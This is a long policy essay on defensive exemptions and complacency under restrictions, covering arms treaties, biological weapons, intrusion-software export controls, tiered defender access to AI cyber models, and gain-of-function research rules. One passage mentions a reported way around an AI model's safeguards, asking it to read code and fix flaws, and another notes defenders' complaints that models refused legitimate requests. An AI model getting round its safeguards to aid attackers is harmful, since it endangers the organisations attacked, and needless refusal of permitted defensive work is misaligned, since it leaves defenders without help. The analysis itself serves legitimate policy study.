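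The nuclear weapons laboratories offer better evidence that people lose skills without practice. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since September 1992. From 1996 to 2008 Congress gave the programme that maintains the weapons without testing $68.9 billion, slightly more than presidents had requested, and its budget grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year before inflation. Each year officials certified that the weapons were safe and reliable. Yet the defence secretary, Robert Gates, warned of a "serious brain drain" of experienced designers. Barry Hannah, who had overseen work on a navy warhead, proposed an annual mock test, in which staff would prepare a shaft and lower a dummy device into it, because people were not retaining the lessons of past tests. Ample funding evidently doesn't preserve every skill, and a hospital could spend heavily on security software while its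 staff forget how to work without computers.

Senators and officials also disagreed for years about whether the government had kept its promises. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of this to the wording of the safeguards, which set goals but no way to measure progress. A legislature that attached a defence package to an AI licence could avoid the problem by specifying, for instance, how many hospitals must be able to restore their records within a day, and by what date.

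The comparison with AI has a serious weakness. Most of the 1963 safeguards protected the nuclear testing that the treaty still allowed, which powerful laboratories and armed services wanted to continue. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that responds to limits on one kind of model by building more of another. Hospital security has no comparable lobby, so it could be neglected even though nuclear testing was not. Monitoring is the safeguard most like hardening, and its record is mixed.

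### Defence spending as the price of a treaty

Later treaties also came with military spending, and *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why. A president knows more than most senators about whether the other side will keep an agreement. Senators have reason to doubt a "dove", who would like to cut military spending anyway and so might sign even a bad deal. They look to a hawkish colleague who understands the subject, and that colleague can demand more military effort in areas the treaty doesn't cover in return for an endorsement. Hawkish presidents have less need of such endorsements, so they make fewer concessions.

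In 1972 President Nixon signed SALT I, which limited missiles and missile defences. According to Miller's *Politics over Promise* (1984), the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on a broad programme of new weapons. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The agreement appears to have stimulated this investment, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said that the administration had been determined to take these steps anyway. Nixon had also requested extra money for Trident before the talks ended, according to Kreps and colleagues, who cite Lynn-Jones.

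President Obama, a dove in this model, had to offer more to get New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, approved. He agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Even here, the treaty does not explain all the spending, because design work on new submarines had already begun by June 2009, as the Congressional Research Service recorded at the time.

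Trachtenberg (2021), a critic of arms control, argues in *Overselling and Underperforming* that the United States cut its arsenal under various treaties but often failed to modernise what remained. Bunn (1990) defends arms control in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, but acknowledges that governments often justify new weapons as bargaining chips during negotiations, then justify further cuts after an agreement by pointing to the smaller threat. Those cuts are sensible if the threat really has shrunk. For example, the proposed treaty on conventional forces in Europe was likely to require the Warsaw Pact, in many categories, to dismantle as many as ten weapons for each one NATO dismantled.

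The public probably had little to do with this. In a Pew survey just before the vote on New START, 52 per cent of Americans had heard only a little about the treaty and 31 per cent had heard nothing. People can't feel safer because of a treaty they don't know about, although better relations between two countries might reassure them. If restrictions on AI make anyone complacent, it is more likely the officials and managers who follow them.

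Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), raises the possibility that if arms control made crises seem very safe, statesmen would feel freer to provoke them. He thought that point was far off, and noted that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a major crisis. A similar risk with AI would be that a government trusts a compute limit enough to connect AI systems to weapons or power stations.

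Judging by the ratification premium, an AI restriction is more likely to bring money for defence when it needs votes in Congress. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so a few doubtful senators can demand something in return for their support. In return for backing a licensing bill, a senator from a state with struggling rural hospitals could ask for help with their security. A president who restricts AI by executive order doesn't have to bargain with Congress, so this easy route, which worries Kapoor and Narayanan, is the least likely to produce a defence package.

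### After the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test, because one of its main parties broke it. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but allowed protective work, and it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

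Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before the convention, so the convention wasn't the reason the United States gave them up. Much of Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, became a cancer research centre, while an army laboratory there continued to work on vaccines and other medical defences. Military spending on biological defence was low in the 1970s, which a lulling effect would explain. But the whole military was under pressure to cut spending after the Vietnam War, and ending the weapons programme also left the country with fewer scientists who knew what such weapons could do.

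When the United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, doctors would have had good reason to stop with or without the Biological Weapons Convention. Smallpox had disappeared from the country more than 20 years earlier, and the vaccine killed a few people each year. But the convention opened for signature that same year, and Soviet scientists later worked on smallpox as a weapon, so a critic could mistake the end of vaccination for a case of a treaty leading a country to neglect its defence.

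American spending on biological defence recovered without any change to the Biological Weapons Convention. The military's biodefence budget grew severalfold in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and federal spending on civilian biodefence soon rose from well under $1 billion a year to several billion. If the convention had made the country complacent, a frightening event was enough to reverse the effect. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because the money came after the attack and vaccines take years to develop.

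Nobody can say how much the United States would have spent on defence without the convention. It might have spent more because it felt less safe, or less because it kept its own biological weapons and relied on the threat of retaliation.

### Chip controls and restricted models

There is little evidence from AI itself. The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but they are a poor test of the lulling effect. They were meant to slow a rival state and did nothing to keep existing models from criminals, so hospital managers had little reason to feel safer. Any later change in hospital security budgets would therefore be very weak evidence of the controls' effect.

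The limited release of Mythos in April 2026 is more relevant, because it was meant to protect organisations like hospitals. Private defensive work increased because the release included Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, and list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that still have weak defences. Members of Congress wrote a letter urging better coordination against cyberattacks, while the administration proposed the $700 million cut to the US cybersecurity agency that the Stimson Center criticised. Agencies usually start preparing a budget more than a year before it takes effect, so officials had probably settled much of the 2027 cut before they heard of Mythos.

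The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* criticises advocates of military spending who start with a successful nuclear treaty, look back for earlier spending and credit it with the success. Blaming the release for the cut would be a similar mistake. Someone who starts with a successful cyberattack and looks back for an earlier AI restriction could just as easily conclude that the restriction created false security.

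A better test would compare budgets within the same hospitals. A limit on AI models that can hack should not affect a hospital's need to spend on fire safety. If spending on network security fell after the limit but spending on fire safety held steady, a general shortage of money would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also ask managers how many attacks they expected. Managers who expected fewer attacks than came would have a false sense of security, while those who expected the attacks but lacked the staff to prepare would suggest competition for resources. The comparison would still fail if something else about network security changed at the same time, such as the price of software.

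### Restrictions that encourage defence

A restriction can also make people more worried, as the limited release of Mythos may have done. A routine licensing system might not, because licences would look like ordinary paperwork after the first few approvals.

Restrictions can also fund defence. If developers spent $100 billion a year on licensed training runs, a 1 per cent fee would raise $1 billion, more than the proposed cut to the cybersecurity agency. However, a limit strict enough to halve that spending would also halve the fee income, just when people might be relying on the limit most.

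Kissinger answered the lulling argument on principle. At a White House briefing on SALT I, he said that the country could not be asked to keep up tension with the Soviet Union just to carry out programmes it needed for its own survival anyway. Applied to AI, his reply implies that hospitals need better security whether or not voters are frightened, so officials should argue for it directly. Fear of public complacency is therefore not a reason to reject a useful restriction, but his reply doesn't ensure that anyone pays for the security, which was Perle's concern.

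Toner's adaptation buffer gives defenders a deadline, because a hospital that expects criminals to have a dangerous model in 18 months knows roughly when it must be ready. The deadline works only if hospitals believe it will hold. If they expect legislators to extend a restriction whenever hospitals are unprepared, each hospital can save money by waiting, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's example build on a flood plain because they expect a levee. The spread of cheap models limits how far a legislature can extend the deadline, but hospital managers may not know that. Grants for hospital security that expire before the restriction would give them a reason to act in time.

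## Defensive exemptions in controls on intrusion software

Defenders often need the same tools that a restriction keeps from attackers. A company that tests a hospital's network has to try to break into it, and a researcher who reports a flaw usually has to show how an attacker could use it. If a rule obstructs this work, defenders will ask for an exemption, and the restriction may end up narrower even though nobody feels any safer. The Biological Weapons Convention allows protective work for a similar reason. In computer security, the longest dispute over such exemptions has been about export controls on intrusion software.

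*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the controls to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add intrusion software to its control lists. The Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree to require licences for exporting the listed goods, but the Arrangement has no power to enforce this.

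The members defined intrusion software roughly as code that gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with this code, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the code itself. The controls were meant to cover the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies, but Just Security warned that the wording did not clearly separate spyware such as FinFisher from ordinary products such as automatic software updaters.

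### The objections of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The rule would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered penetration-testing products, which find weaknesses in a network by attacking it, and unpublished research on software flaws. The bureau planned to refuse most applications for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. The bureau expected to soften the rule by giving broad licences to trusted users, and it asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

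It received almost 300 comments, and many commenters said that it would. Defenders have to share information quickly with people in other countries, but under the draft an American researcher might have needed a licence even to show an exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's software and the licence took six weeks, the company would start work on a patch six weeks late, while a criminal who found the same flaw could use it without waiting for a licence. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, Katie Moussouris, a security executive who later advised the US negotiators, said that the controls would "interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself".

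Some critics, such as Symantec and FireEye, sold security products and had a commercial reason to object. But human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the draft. Privacy International had campaigned to keep spyware from repressive governments, yet its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) found that the draft lacked clear protection for research. An objection from a group that wants the restriction is better evidence that the draft was too broad than one from a company that would have to pay for licences.

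The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 the commerce secretary promised to seek removal of the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar list, but that December the other members would not agree even to narrower wording.

### The exemptions of 2017 and 2021

The members did agree to narrower wording in December 2017. They limited the software control to products designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates. They also exempted technical knowledge that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms cover communication with people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", so the exemption applies to a researcher who sends details of a flaw to the software's maker, but not to one who sells them to a spyware company. Another note preserved governments' right to check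 that exporters were complying.

The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021, almost eight years after Wassenaar members agreed to the originals. The US controls took effect in March 2022. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) also sets out a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled tools to many recipients without applying for a licence.

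| Recipient | When an exporter can send intrusion tools without a licence |
|---|---|
| Private organisation in most countries | For authorised use |
| Bank, insurer, health-care provider or US subsidiary in a country such as China | For authorised use |
| Other private organisation in a country such as China | For vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Government body in a country of concern | Not under this exception, apart from narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
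| Anyone in an embargoed country | Not under this exception |

The most important limit is that exporters can't rely on the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool to compromise a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". Spyware gets onto a phone without its owner's permission, so a company needs a licence to sell it even to an ally's police force.

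The exporter decides whether a sale qualifies, without advance approval, and the government can investigate later. The exemption for technical knowledge is broader because it applies to any recipient, including a foreign government.

The bureau expected its rule to have little effect on legitimate work. But *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the exception as so dependent on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. If so, the exception may still have been too narrow for defenders.

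The exemptions also made the restriction easier to adopt. The United States refused to implement the 2013 controls as they stood but implemented the revised version. This fits the earlier model, in which a legislature chooses a level of restriction. If exempting defenders halves the cost of each unit of restriction, from 10 to 5, the best level rises from 2.30 to 3.00, so a narrower rule can lead to more restriction of the people it targets.

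### Repair or loophole

The changes of 2017 and 2021 mostly repaired the rule rather than creating loopholes, because they mainly exempted activities that it was never meant to stop. A company selling a spyware toolkit to a repressive government still needs a licence.

Some gaps remain in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that the rule doesn't control exploits themselves, even unpublished ones. But Wassenaar members chose to leave exploits out in 2013, before there were any defensive exemptions.

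Vulnerability disclosure to companies in China is a harder case. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days. An American researcher who lawfully tells a Chinese company about a flaw may also be telling the Chinese state, possibly before a patch exists. Removing the exemption for these disclosures would leave the company's customers, some of them American, using software with a flaw that its maker doesn't know about.

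Licence statistics are a poor measure of whether exemptions have weakened the controls. Exporters do not apply for a licence when they use an exemption, so applications will fall whether exporters use the exemption as intended or abuse it. Refusals are hardly more informative, since a company that expects a refusal may not apply.

In well-known spyware cases, the controls failed because governments approved the exports or the company allegedly evaded the rules. Italy gave the company Hacking Team a general licence to export its spyware, then withdrew it in 2016. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. None of these cases depended on an exemption for defenders. This suggests that permissive licensing and evasion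 contributed more than the exemptions did to the spyware market's growth after 2013 and again after 2017.

Governments kept trying to restrict spyware after they had exempted defenders. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports kept the Wassenaar exemptions but added a control on unlisted surveillance products. Exporters need permission if the authorities tell them that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations, and must notify the authorities if their own checks show that it is. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools, and it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments in 2025. Spyware scandals probably explain both efforts better than the exemptions do, but there is little sign here that exempting defenders made governments complacent.

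### Access to AI models for defenders only

AI developers now face a similar problem, because a model that can find software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made the Mythos Preview model available to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

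In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

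Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone in response. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials appeared to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same and that defenders used this capability every day.

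The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported, and lifted the controls on both models at the end of June. The order had repeated a problem with the 2015 draft by treating nationality as a sign of danger, although defenders work in international teams.

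In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three tiers. OpenAI has a similar scheme, which it now calls Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Main checks before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming reported flaws | Identity, description of the work, account security |
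| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks to test defences | The same, plus evidence of security expertise |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Defense Access | Identity and trust checks, with a physical security key for individuals |
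| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | Review of the organisation, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

In April, only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use Mythos. Now a paying individual who passes the checks can use it for defensive work, but the safeguards vary by tier, so access to the model no longer guarantees access to all of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) bans some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members need separate approval to use the model on behalf of customers.

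Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Spyware is sold to the same kinds of customer, so the company's exemption for defenders reflects one of the concerns behind the 2013 controls.

### Checking what defenders do

An AI company can supervise defenders more closely than an exporter can. Once a penetration-testing product is on a customer's computer, the seller may never learn how the customer uses it. Anthropic runs Mythos for its customers and by default keeps records of their use, so it can look for misuse and withdraw access. Some customers are exempt from this record-keeping, which makes misuse harder to investigate.

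But the company that checks customers also sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to approve more of them. It also decides which defenders get an advantage over others. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI had criticised this sort of selection in April, when its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed objective, increasingly automated checks instead.

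Automated checks can fail on a large scale. OpenAI later found a technical fault in its verification process, revoked access for the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply.

Even a check that works equally well for everyone lets in more attackers as a programme grows. Suppose one applicant in 100 is an attacker and the check catches 95 per cent of attackers. With 200 applicants, the chance that any attacker gets through is about one in ten, but with 300,000, about 150 would get through. Each new member probably also adds less benefit, because the first partners maintained software that millions of people use, while many later ones protect only their own networks. This is a good reason to give later members access to fewer of the model's abilities and to watch for misuse after approval.

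OpenAI's scheme began in February 2026, and by April the company was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In June OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in products for their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. In August it offered vetted defenders the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had complained that AI models were refusing legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

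The number of approved defenders is growing, but individual defenders still have more restricted access to the newest and most capable models. By late November, OpenAI was offering individuals with Daybreak Blue fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Daybreak Red.

This is roughly what Toner's adaptation buffer implies. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, keeping Mythos from ordinary defenders protects very little. Wider access would then be rational offsetting, if Anthropic is right about how soon its rivals will catch up.

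Some checks have become stricter on paper, which makes widening easier to defend than if they had been weakened to make room for more members. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to get a physical security key. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop even its lowest tier from using long-lived access keys, which a thief could reuse. These measures protect approved accounts from outsiders, but do little about a member who lied on the application. To judge that risk, people outside the companies would need to know how many applicants each company had approved, refused and later removed in each tier, and how much misuse it had found.

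## Defensive exemptions in controls on pathogen research

The international ban on biological weapons contains its own exemption for defensive work. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, countries promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a tank of bacteria is legal can therefore depend on whether it is meant for vaccines or weapons.

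The negotiators had good reasons to judge work by its purpose. A ban on particular germs would have stopped doctors from studying the diseases those germs cause, and a weapons programme could have escaped it by using a germ that wasn't on the list. But purpose is hard to check. Vaccine makers and weapon makers need much of the same equipment and knowledge, and even if the convention provided for inspections, inspectors would see only indirect signs of purpose, such as how much a laboratory produces. An army laboratory that studies weapons agents can hardly offer any lawful reason for the work except defence. A cheating laboratory would give the same reason, so other countries learn very little from hearing it.

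Secrecy makes a state's claim that its pathogen research is defensive even less convincing. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had believed that the United States had one too until he toured American sites in 1991.

### The projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well such a weapon would work. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. Military intelligence planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

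Officials said that all three were defensive, and each addressed a question that a defender might reasonably ask. The bomb was the hardest to justify, because a second part of Article I bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective work. The project's supporters could reply that a model built for testing was not designed for hostile use, but its legality would then again depend on what the builders intended.

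Critics also complained that the United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange. Six weeks before the article appeared, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement on declarations and laboratory visits, partly because it might have exposed American biodefence work. One fair test of a defensive claim is whether the country making it would accept the same claim from a rival, and few American officials would have believed a defensive explanation if inspectors had found a model germ bomb in Iraq that year.

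### The laboratories built after 2001

The anthrax letters sent that autumn ended most of this argument and led to a large expansion of defensive work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent about $50 million on biodefence research in 2001 and more than $1.5 billion a year soon afterwards. A 2004 law set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

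Much of the research needed high-containment laboratories, which have special ventilation and other barriers to keep germs in. In 2004, there were 415 laboratories at the second-highest safety level registered to handle the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. By 2008 there were 1,362, and nearly 15,000 people had permission to work with these germs and toxins.

The United States tightened its restrictions in the same years. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register the dangerous germs they held and staff to pass background checks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that spending on defence weakens support for restrictions, because the attack was a reason to increase both.

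The expansion also added risks that don't depend on anyone feeling safer, because every new laboratory is another place where an accident can happen and every new employee is someone who might misuse a germ. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that led to the expansion. But Ivins already had access in 2001, so the case shows the danger of insiders and not the effect of adding more of them.

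Accidents provide better evidence about the expansion. In 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. The next year, the Pentagon discovered that an army site in Utah had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received some, often for work on detecting an attack. Nobody died in either case.

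Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance per year of deliberately releasing a germ. With 5,000 people, the chance of at least one release in 20 years is about 10 per cent. With 15,000, it is 26 per cent. The larger programme can still be worthwhile if it makes releases less harmful. If it raises the number of releases from all sources by a fifth, total harm still falls as long as the new vaccines and drugs reduce the harm from each release by more than a sixth.

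Nobody in government has the job of making that comparison with real figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended a single body to assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), the government had not acted on that recommendation by December 2025, although it had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the past decade.

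### The pause of 2014 and its exceptions

A narrower dispute concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but some could make a pathogen more deadly or help it spread. Bird flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments in 2012. After laboratory accidents in 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research.

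In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the respiratory route in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Testing of naturally occurring viruses could generally continue, and the head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Officials expected a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017.

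NIH at first identified 18 affected projects, according to the U.S. Government's FAQ. The final number was 21, and 10 of them received exceptions over the following years, NIH director Francis Collins told the New York Times, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

The pause exempted almost half of the projects it covered, but that alone doesn't show that it failed. All ten exceptions were for research on influenza or MERS, and MERS was then a new disease with no vaccine, so work on it could plausibly meet the test of urgency. The pause may also have covered too much to begin with, as the draft rule on intrusion software did. Its weakness was that agencies judged the urgency of projects they had themselves chosen to fund. The number of exceptions doesn't show how strictly the agencies applied the test.

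### The exclusions of 2017

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause the same day that its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a permanent review system. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that would probably both spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

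The 2017 framework excluded two whole categories of defensive work: surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and activities associated with developing and producing vaccines. During the 2014 pause, by contrast, a scientist who wanted an exception needed an agency head to find that the particular project was urgent. Under the framework, vaccine work never reached the departmental reviewers, so they could not ask whether it was urgent or whether a safer method existed.

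Proposals that reached reviewers had to meet eight criteria, including that no safer approach would answer the same question equally well. If a proposal failed any criterion, the reviewers recommended against funding it, but the funding agency made the final decision.

The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that HHS had reviewed only three proposals since 2017, all referred by NIH. This could mean that little research was dangerous enough to need review, that the exclusions exempted most such research, or that agencies were failing to refer projects they should have. GAO could not determine which explanation was correct, but in 2023 it recommended clearer terms so that agencies would identify the same kinds of project. That year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended that the government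 end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

The U.S. Government issued a broader policy in 2024 that merged its review of these pathogens with its review of other research that could be misused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

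### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have serious consequences for society and might lead to one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. It no longer required a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report each one to the White House science office.

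After NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) that June, the agency suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article first published by 科技导报. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that the suspension had also stopped antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars all government funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might fall into this category can receive money only after an independent board confirms that they don't.

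The policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. But it has no separate exemption for an experiment that meets the definition of dangerous research and would also help with a vaccine. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The board can review a project in 30 days instead of 90 if the project is necessary for the response to a declared emergency or critical to national security, but the ban still applies.

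| Rule | Treatment of defensive work | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Agency heads can exempt urgent projects | 21 projects affected, 10 exempted |
| 2017 framework | Surveillance and vaccine work excluded | 3 proposals reviewed by early 2023 |
| 2025 suspension | Agencies can make exceptions but must report them to the White House | 40 projects paused |
| 2026 policy | Countermeasures allowed, with faster review for emergencies and national security | Board must report its recommendations publicly each year |

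A refusal rate would be the most useful number for judging whether reviewers were strict, but these figures don't include one, and three reviews would be too few to calculate it. GAO also found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but doesn't share this more widely.

The new system was still not fully working in late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies until mid-October to set up the board and until 17 November to publish guidance. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would be mid-January. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates for researchers, still listed the policy as awaiting guidance and the flagged projects as paused. Some of those projects had been waiting for about 17 months.

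### Whether countermeasures need dangerous research

Supporters of gain-of-function research think it can show which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic and help scientists prepare treatments before one starts. Infectious disease experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the new limits could leave the country less ready for outbreaks. NTI, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, welcomed parts of the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but said the order threatened research that protects Americans.

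The evidence that pathogen research leads to vaccines and treatments depends on how broadly the research is defined. In 2023, GAO credited research on pandemic pathogens with producing vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. Its 2026 report covered only research that could make a microbe more harmful to people. GAO found that this work had taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had directly led to vaccines or treatments. The review was small, drawing on 11 relevant publications (seven of them commentaries), seven policy reports and interviews with eight experts. It shows that experts disagree but does not establish that the research is useless.

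The success of vaccine research as a whole is a poor argument for exempting its most dangerous part. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the particular experiment would help and that a safer one would not help as much. The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework both called for this comparison.

Overly strict rules also have drawbacks. GAO warned in 2023 that a limitation in the law could force HHS to choose between slowing the response to an emergency and leaving high-risk research without proper oversight. A good exemption would let officials respond quickly and still oversee the research properly.

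### When an exemption erodes the rule

An exemption for defenders is justified if it allows work that the rule was never meant to stop, or work that reduces more risk than it creates. Sequencing a virus that is already spreading would easily qualify. A risky experiment during an outbreak would also qualify if doctors needed the result and had no safer way to get it, but the exemption should end once they no longer need the result.

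An exemption erodes the rule when officials accept the defensive label in place of this judgement. One sign would be researchers describing the same experiments as vaccine development once vaccine work became exempt. Another would be national security exceptions increasing without a matching increase in the threat, especially if the officials who approved them also ran the projects. A high number of exemptions is weak evidence of erosion on its own, because ten justified exceptions out of 21 would do less damage than one unjustified exception for the most dangerous project.

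By these standards, the 2026 policy is stronger than the 2014 pause because a board without a stake in the project reviews the difficult cases. But it still relies on scientists to identify those cases, since each applicant must state in writing whether the research is or might be dangerous gain-of-function work. Funding agencies check these statements, and the board may audit up to 25 per cent of those that report no such work. If the board audited 25 per cent, a laboratory that wrongly reported no such work in four proposals would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one audit. At 5 per cent, the chance would be 19 per cent. Publishing the number of audits, and how often they found a mistake, would show whether dangerous work was escaping review through the exemption for ordinary research.

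In the article on 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, says it is very uncertain how the policy will work in practice and that it could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Vague wording can make a policy both too lax and too strict, because a cautious scientist will abandon a harmless study while a careless one decides that the definition doesn't apply.

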